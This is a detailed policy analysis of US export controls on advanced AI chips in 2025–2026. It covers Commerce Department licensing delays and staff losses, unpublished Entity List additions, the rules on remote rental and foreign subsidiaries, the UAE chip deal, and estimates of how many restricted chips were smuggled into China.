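On 29 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent Lutnick and Kessler a letter accusing them of letting work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) come to a stop. Warren opposes the administration, but most of her figures come from other sources, including BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* and Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026).

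| Warren's claim | Original source | Context |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department lost about 20% of its staff | A GAO report on the federal workforce, June 2026 | Covers the whole department, including the Census Bureau and the weather service |
| The average license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 | BIS annual reports | The average was already 60 days in 2024 |
| BIS processed 20% fewer applications in 2025 than its 2019–2023 average | BIS annual reports | Companies also submitted fewer applications |
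| BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025 | BIS's published notices | Warren also asks about "four additions" in 2026, probably a slip for four published notices |
| BIS refused to list more than 100 companies | Reuters, June 2026 | Relies on anonymous sources; BIS did not answer the question directly |

### Staff losses

BIS has lost about the same share of its staff as the department as a whole. It had 101 fewer employees in April 2026 than in 2024, a fall of 19%, according to government personnel figures in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics. This fits GAO's count of 585 funded positions in 2024, 52 of them vacant, since 101 is 19% of the 533 filled positions.

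Export Administration, the unit that handles licenses and writes the rules, had 218 positions in 2024, only one more than in 2013, although the number of applications BIS processed had grown by 53% between 2013 and 2023. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the staff had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licenses and at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of the 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

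Many of those who left had been at BIS for a decade or more. Matt Borman, who led the writing of the 2022 controls on Russia, was one of the first to leave. "He holds the place together," a former colleague said in Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*. Former officials said that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many technologies, so a single departure could leave it without an expert.

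A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of the employees who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked after Trump took office. The person also said BIS aimed to add 100 people by July 2026. Congress had raised BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%, but most of that money was for enforcement. Kessler asked for another $215 million for 2027, partly to hire more than 300 enforcement officers, according to the political news service Legis1. Those officers may catch more smugglers, but they do not replace the engineers who assess license applications.

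Poor planning at BIS predates the Trump administration. GAO found that the agency last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016 and apparently stopped using it after a year.

### Who approves licenses now

Political appointees began to review individual license applications within weeks of Trump's return to office. In February 2025 James Rockas, then the acting head of BIS, asked to examine many new applications, and BIS put them on hold. A former senior official complained to senators that staff were printing out applications that all the departments had agreed on and giving them to Rockas to decide himself.

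Kessler took over in March 2025. Several people told Bloomberg that he has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, many of them routine, and his predecessors rarely looked at individual ones. The regulations give him, as under secretary, the job of deciding appeals but no other defined role in licensing. When companies complain about delays, he reportedly tells them to call him. Bloomberg also reported that Lutnick often demands the final word.

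Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than 20 people, all anonymous. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said closer control had not caused a backlog. In November 2026, however, former Commerce officials accused Lutnick by name of "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. A White House spokesman had earlier acknowledged and praised BIS's "nimble and hands-on approach".

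### Are licenses really slower?

The official averages do not show that the current administration slowed licensing by much. Twenty-two days of the 24-day increase between 2023 and 2025 came in 2024, under President Biden. BIS also points out that its 2025 average is well below the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

But the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it can hide a growing backlog of difficult ones. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, processes 95 of them in 40 days each and leaves the other five pending. The reported average is 40 days. It rises to 58 only when BIS finishes those five, after 400 days each.

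CSIS surveyed 31 exporters between January and March 2026, and 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days for license decisions. Only 22% said their average was within the 90-day limit. Exporters who listed China as a primary market had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. Several said applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final approval stage, waiting for guidance from BIS's leaders.

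The CSIS sample is small, and dissatisfied companies were probably more likely to answer. Two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, whose applications are harder than most. A survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) also found applications pending for one to two years, though the council's members have an obvious interest in faster licenses. Waits that long are hard to dismiss as selective complaining, but the surveys provide little evidence about the typical license for an ordinary product going to an ally.

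BIS processed about 37,900 applications in 2023 but only 30,500 in 2025, and the drop has several possible causes. The person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that companies submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024. Some may have given up because of the delays, since several companies told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain sales. Staff losses could also explain much of the drop. BIS processed about 174 applications per Export Administration position in 2023, and 30,500 applications spread over four-fifths as many positions is about the same rate. The lower volume is therefore weak evidence that Kessler's reviews slowed the agency down, and the applications that exporters say are stuck at the last stage are better evidence.

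### More than 100 unpublished listings

BIS added 465 entries to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. It added none from October 2025 until at least late July 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a CSIS researcher quoted by Reuters.

Two people told Reuters that the committee kept voting in 2025 and approved listings for more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, but that the Commerce Department never published them. One source said at least 75 of the companies worked in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Others had supplied Russian drones that Polish authorities recovered in September 2025. A third source said officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

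Several sources said that Kessler had avoided blacklisting Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. The timing supports their account, since Trump and Xi agreed on their trade truce at the end of October 2025. BIS replied only that it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

How much a listing matters in practice depends on the company. DeepSeek needs a license to import advanced AI chips whether or not BIS lists it. A listing matters more for CXMT, which needs machines and parts that other controls may not cover. It may matter most for obscure companies, because an American supplier of ordinary electronics has no other easy way to learn that a customer makes parts for Russian drones.

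The administration's best defense is that it gives listed companies far fewer licenses. BIS says it granted them only 16 new ones between April and December 2025, for special cases such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. It counts more than 2,100 under Biden, most of them for supplying SMIC and Huawei. That is roughly 21 a year, compared with 525 under Biden. BIS also allowed such sales before Biden took office. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that it approved about $335 billion in applications involving listed parties in China between 2018 and 2023, a period that includes most of Trump's first term. Actual shipments were probably smaller, because an approval only sets a maximum. Refusing licenses for listed companies also does not restrict companies that BIS never lists.

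The pause angered both parties in Congress. *White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick's ouster amid Nvidia export concerns* (2026) reports that by November 2026 criticism of Lutnick had grown so strong that White House officials were discussing his removal, although one official said Trump had complete confidence in him. Less than two weeks later, BIS listed Megaspeed, a decision that Revell (2026) connects to the Nvidia scandal in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. The seven new entries are all companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so they do not include DeepSeek or CXMT.

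### How much discretion should officials have?

The need for speed is a good reason to let officials write rules without public comment. If BIS spent six months consulting on a ban, Chinese companies would stockpile in the meantime, as they did with high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to give companies a full hearing before listing them, since the evidence may come from an informant or an intercepted message. But neither speed nor secrecy justifies leaving license applications undecided for a year, or having the head of the agency review routine ones.

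China's power to retaliate is a better argument for holding back listings. Days after BIS issued its rule on affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths and cited the rule as part of its justification. Both governments then suspended their measures. Bloomberg's sources say career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, but the person familiar with BIS disputes this. An administration that expects similar retaliation has a reason to delay a hundred listings, and weighing that risk is a job for the president more than for a committee of officials. But delaying them could teach China to retaliate whenever it wants a control removed.

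A fixed procedure brings in people who know the technology, and it treats applicants more equally. Several companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what had happened to their applications. Kessler's reported offer to take calls is also unequal, because the head of a large chipmaker will get through more easily than a small exporter. An influential official can also speed up some approvals and not others, as when Kessler reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

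Following the normal procedure does not guarantee strict controls, however. Case-by-case reviews have historically ended in approval more than 90% of the time, according to Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary during Trump's first term. The departments followed the normal procedure when they approved most of the licenses for Huawei and SMIC.

Officials can also bargain while disclosing what they concede. When BIS suspended the affiliates rule, it published a notice with an end date, so exporters and Congress knew what the United States had given up and for how long. It published nothing about the hundred listings, and American companies can keep supplying many of those customers without knowing that four departments consider them a security risk.

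## Do the rules cover chips in third countries and computing power rented from abroad?

A Chinese AI developer that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can try to use them in another country. It can have a foreign subsidiary buy them or rent them remotely from someone else's data center. BIS says buying through a foreign subsidiary has required a license since November 2023, though some US officials believe confused rules left that route open for a year. Remote rental was generally lawful until November 2026, and still is on a smaller scale.

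A ban on shipments to China doesn't stop Chinese developers from using chips in third countries or renting computing power abroad, because the chips never enter China. The developers mostly want the trained model, which is a file they can send over the internet. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could send that from Malaysia to China in an hour and a half.

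### Why renting was not an export

The EAR apply to hardware, software and technology that someone sends or transfers abroad. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to these rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer sends data and gets results back, but the chips stay in the data center. A Malaysian data center could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could have shipped to that company without a license.

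BIS narrowed this freedom slightly in May 2025, when it warned that sellers might need a license if they knew a data center would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. Foreign companies also risked being added to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Training models for ordinary commercial use remained lawful.

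One argument for allowing rentals is that the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer at any time, which a seller can't do after shipping a chip to Shenzhen. Another is that the rent goes to a company that buys American hardware. But cutting off a customer does not recover a model the customer has already copied home, and the owner may not know what the customer is training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

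The Biden administration tried to deal with both routes by limiting how many chips most countries could import. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import them fairly freely. License applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. *The Final Countdown* (Zipp, 2025) counts about 150 countries between these two groups.

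Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

By default, BIS would approve applications up to the cap and refuse those above it. A government could double its cap by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Small orders, totaling up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year, would not count toward the cap.

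A cap limits how much computing power a country can rent to anyone, so officials don't have to investigate each customer. But the standard cap was the same for every country in the middle group, so India's was no higher than Iceland's. Poland, a NATO member, was also in that group. Nvidia called the rule misguided.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it left the rule in the regulations. A year later, GAO, the audit office of Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce it counted as a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The department had argued that it was only describing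 how it would use its discretion. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected GAO's conclusions to have little practical effect because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

The replacement took 18 months. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that BIS twice drafted rules but did not issue them. In July 2025, according to Asia Times, the press reported plans for controls on Malaysia and Thailand. BIS adopted none that year. Meanwhile, the 2023 rules still required licenses to export advanced chips to about 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East but not Malaysia or Singapore.

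### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. The best-known case is the United Arab Emirates, where the main buyer is G42, an AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to tighten its own rules against diversion. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, one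 year's imports would be ten times the three-year cap under the Diffusion Rule.

Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said both had to meet strict security and reporting conditions.

Critics pointed to G42's past dealings with Huawei and other Chinese companies. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. The company denied wrongdoing and said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April under a security agreement backed by the U.S. and UAE governments.

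David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded to fears of diversion by pointing out that modern AI servers come in racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector could visit the data center and count them. Such inspections are a good check against smuggling, at least if inspectors visit regularly, but they don't address remote access, because a rack in Abu Dhabi looks the same whether the customer is in Dubai or Beijing.

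Negotiating with each country separately lets the US government tailor conditions to each buyer, and gives it something to withhold if the buyer breaks them. But a country's supply of chips then depends on what its leaders can offer and whom they can reach in Washington, whereas under the Diffusion Rule, governments could work out from the caps what they were entitled to.

### Had the rule on subsidiaries lapsed?

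On 31 May 2026, BIS published a notice stating that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a license for advanced AI chips. Two days earlier, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It argued that the requirement had not been in force for the past year.

The dispute comes from a change in where the requirement appeared in the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the sequence:

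1. In November 2023 BIS began to require a license for advanced AI chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was.
2. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the faster class of chips, into the section that contained the new worldwide license.
3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

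BIS maintains that it suspended only what was new in the Diffusion Rule, and that the license requirement for subsidiaries predates the rule. If the suspension had covered that requirement too, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for slower chips but not for the best ones, because the requirement for slower chips had stayed in its original section. That odd result supports BIS's reading. According to Hawkins, some companies also kept applying for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

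But BIS had told its staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and had not publicly made an exception for subsidiaries outside the 45 countries. GAO had described the policy as "categorical" less than three weeks before the notice. The license requirement probably formally existed throughout, but BIS would find it hard to punish a company that had relied on the 2025 press release.

The memo also claimed that BIS had confirmed the gap in writing to one company in the spring of 2026. A BIS official told Hawkins this was false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed it in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

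Nvidia and AMD could not have used the gap, because BIS had sent each of them a letter requiring licenses. But most customers buy the chips already built into servers, and the letters did not bind the companies that build those servers. A single anonymous industry source told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that exports to Chinese subsidiaries that year totaled hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though no gap existed. Hawkins reported days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

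The notice let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had, "until further notice". It did not mention the foundry rule, which depends on the same worldwide license. Warren complained about this in a July letter to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, either at one data center or across several that are linked to work as a unit:

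12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can therefore supply Chinese customers with 757 H100s without this license. Those are far too few chips to train a frontier model in 2026, but in about five months they could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. The definition also does not seem to prevent a developer from renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators.

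BIS attached the license requirement to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. It relied on a definition already in the EAR, under which a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in who uses an item, or for what purpose, within the same foreign country. If a data center buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it has made a transfer even though the chips haven't moved.

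This reasoning works less well for chips that were already serving Chinese customers, since their use has not changed. That may be why BIS worded the requirement for these data centers differently. BIS gives them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

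The data center license does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. Chinese internet companies can keep renting large clusters for this purpose, though an operator that respects its customers' privacy may have to trust what they say they are running.

BIS also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt from this second license if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption makes some sense on security grounds, since US officials can more easily demand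 records from an American company. But it also gives Microsoft or Amazon an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, even if the competitor has followed the rules.

### A Malaysian data center, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor owns 2,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 1,000 chips have a total processing performance of 15.8 million, above the new limit.

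| What the company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys more H100s for Malaysian customers | No license in practice | License |
| Rents 1,000 H100s to the Chinese developer | No license | License |
| Rents the developer only 700 | No license | No license |
| Rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for its recommender system | No license | No license |
| Sells H100s to the developer's Malaysian subsidiary | License, according to BIS | License |

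The Johor company can either apply for a license to keep its customer or take back at least 243 chips. If it does neither by 17 February, it risks losing access to new American chips. An American-owned company in Johor could buy more H100s without a license but would still need a license to rent 1,000 of them to the Chinese developer.

BIS will consider applications case by case. Ninety days may not be enough, given the waits that exporters reported to CSIS. Many operators may decide that a Chinese customer is no longer worth the trouble, particularly since Nvidia has warned its customers that the rule could expose them to legal action (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

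AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. That figure covers less than three weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once operators have licenses. The firm expects Chinese developers to train more models at home and run the finished ones abroad. That would fit the 12 million limit, because a company can divide the work of answering users among many small clusters much more easily than a large training run.

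### Who wrote it

BIS issued the rule, but its press release described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement followed a public quarrel. On 11 November Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over delays in keeping Nvidia chips from China. The administration disputed this, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026). Two days later, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* that Bessent himself had said the Treasury, Defense and State departments all favored restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company,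 but only Commerce could impose them. BIS filed the new rule three days after that report.

Bessent had already been expanding the Treasury's role in technology policy. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes the unusually broad limits he proposed in October on American investment in Chinese technology. However, the Treasury is responsible for investment rules, not export controls.

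The arrangement is probably lawful. The 2018 act gives power over exports to the president, who must exercise it mainly through the Commerce Department, and the department formally issued the rule. The press release is weaker evidence of who drafted the rule. BIS had its own unissued drafts, which the Treasury may have used, and Commerce officials may have wanted to distance themselves from a rule they expected industry to dislike.

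Even so, the agency that normally writes export controls publicly denied responsibility for the most important one of the year. Commerce did not fill the gap left by the 2025 withdrawal for 18 months, and a rule appeared after another cabinet secretary and the White House staff took over. This suggests that the timing of the controls depends heavily on which officials have the president's support. BIS must still carry out the rule, so its reduced staff now has to license chips for five more countries and judge data centers' Chinese customers.

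## How many restricted chips have reached China?

Smugglers have also taken restricted chips into China itself. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured here in 8-bit operations per second. The interval is wide mostly because the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling nobody has noticed.

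### From the maker to the last buyer

Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build Nvidia's chips into servers, which they sell to cloud companies and distributors. A distributor may sell to a smaller reseller, often in another country. Each seller checks its own customer, but in practice nobody tracks a server to its final owner. After two or three sales, Nvidia may not know who has the server, and the last reseller may never have dealt with an American company. American penalties depend largely on what a seller knew or chose to ignore, so each extra sale makes it easier for the companies at the top of the chain to say they didn't know where the servers went.

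CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in various countries. In the other, a working cloud company outside China buys large numbers of chips directly from a server builder or chipmaker and sends some of them to China. The second route is probably harder to spot from paperwork, because a company with a data center has an obvious reason to order thousands of chips.

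*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by Harithas, divides chip smuggling into purchase, customs, departure from port and transshipment through other countries. Harithas argues that evasion is likely more common than people suspect, because smugglers can combine tactics from several stages. Selling the chips once they are in China doesn't break Chinese law, so sellers can advertise, and much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from their advertisements.

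### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the Californian server builder Supermicro in 1993. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two others, a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office and an outside broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and that the company then sent them on to China. The indictment calls this company "Company-1" and does not name Supermicro, which Fortune (2026) identified as the manufacturer. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

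Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That is the value of the orders, though news stories often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The indictment says that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It also says that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China, which implies more than $1.25 billion worth.

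Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The defendants allegedly deceived two sets of inspectors. When Supermicro's own compliance staff audited Company-1 in August 2025, they saw a warehouse of non-working replica servers. The real servers were already in China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun helped stage replicas again in December for an inspection by a Commerce Department officer. An end-use check that only counts servers is evidently weak evidence that the real ones have not been diverted.

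Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

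### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI starts with a list of allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All other cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The number of H100-equivalents is higher than the number of chips because many of the chips are newer. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips were B200s:

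40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000

Two cases make up about 90% of the total, and neither is certain. The Megaspeed entry covers chips that the Singapore cloud company imported but Nvidia could not find in Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to Grunewald.

Epoch AI allows for such doubts. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. It then keeps about 80% of the result, to allow for inaccurate reporting in general. With the middle of each range, and the smaller cases left whole, the sum is:

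(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The known cases thus support a figure of about 153,000. To get from there to a total, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. It uses a median of about 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. At the two ends of that range:

153,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 191,000

153,000 ÷ 0.1 = 1,530,000

Epoch AI's interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the range. With a detection rate of 25%, the same calculation gives 612,000, somewhat above Epoch's median of 530,000, probably because Epoch's model also discounts the smaller cases. If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed and that entry is removed, the estimate falls to about 435,000.

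Epoch AI estimated the detection rate without using data on chips, basing it partly on the rates for tax evasion (which it puts at 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

This is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong in either direction. A rate of 25% means that for every chip investigators or reporters have found, three more went unnoticed. Billion-dollar schemes are probably easier to detect than small resellers, because they leave more records and involve more people. If so, applying one rate to everything overstates the total. The total could also be too low, because cases take a long time to become public. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, and other investigations may have been equally far along when Epoch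 made its list.

Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000. Given the discounts above, the total is that high only if less than about half of all smuggling has been discovered. That is likely, but "almost certain" seems too strong.

### A second estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI's other method starts with sellers in China, whom journalists have counted and interviewed. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. Since the ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

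75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Epoch thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. Including the rest raises the estimate to about 146,000. A few very large sellers can push the true total well above this. The model allows for even larger sellers in part of 2025, because the Financial Times found one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips in the months when the United States blocked the H20. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

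To combine the methods, Epoch AI repeatedly draws one possible total from each and averages the two, giving more weight to the estimate from known cases. A very low draw from one method rarely coincides with a very low draw from the other, so the averages spread less than either set of draws. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, while the separate ones start at 180,000 and 230,000. Very high draws also pull the averages up, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, despite its lower weight.

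The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They are only partly independent, because five cases appear on both of Epoch's lists and both methods rely heavily on the same few news investigations. The wider, separate intervals probably reflect the uncertainty better.

### How the other estimates compare

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It drew on reports by six news outlets and its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

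In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published its estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which takes the CNAS figure for 2024, counts each chip as one H100, and adds a simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e |

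(H100e stands for H100-equivalents. The last row does not add up exactly because the figures are medians.)

More than half of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates for 2025 comes from the number of chips. Epoch estimates 280,000 and puts ChinaTalk's figure at 216,000. The rest arises because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch's evidence for that share is fairly good. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after and most widely available model in the Chinese market in mid-2025.

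The three estimates roughly agree, but they share sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its assumptions about the number and size of sellers largely from CNAS, and it thanks the people behind both other estimates for their feedback. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both rely on the Supermicro indictment. News of that case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

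Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The importing country's records are probably more reliable, as with the chips that went to Russia. At about $31,000 a chip, the average for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips.

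The gap also has innocent explanations. Countries often disagree about trade that passes through a third place, since one country may record where the goods were made while the other records where they went next. Some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Others may already be on Epoch's list, so the gap supports the general scale of the estimates, but adding it to them could count some servers twice.

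### New cases since April 2026

Open records still show only a tiny part of the trade. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. At the same average price per chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 440 chips, roughly a thousandth of what the larger estimates imply. Kondi says her figures almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

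*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, was arrested on 1 October 2026 over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Later that month, Malaysia stopped $12.2 million worth of falsely described servers bound for another Asian country, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The Malaysian case would not add to Epoch's total, which excludes failed attempts.

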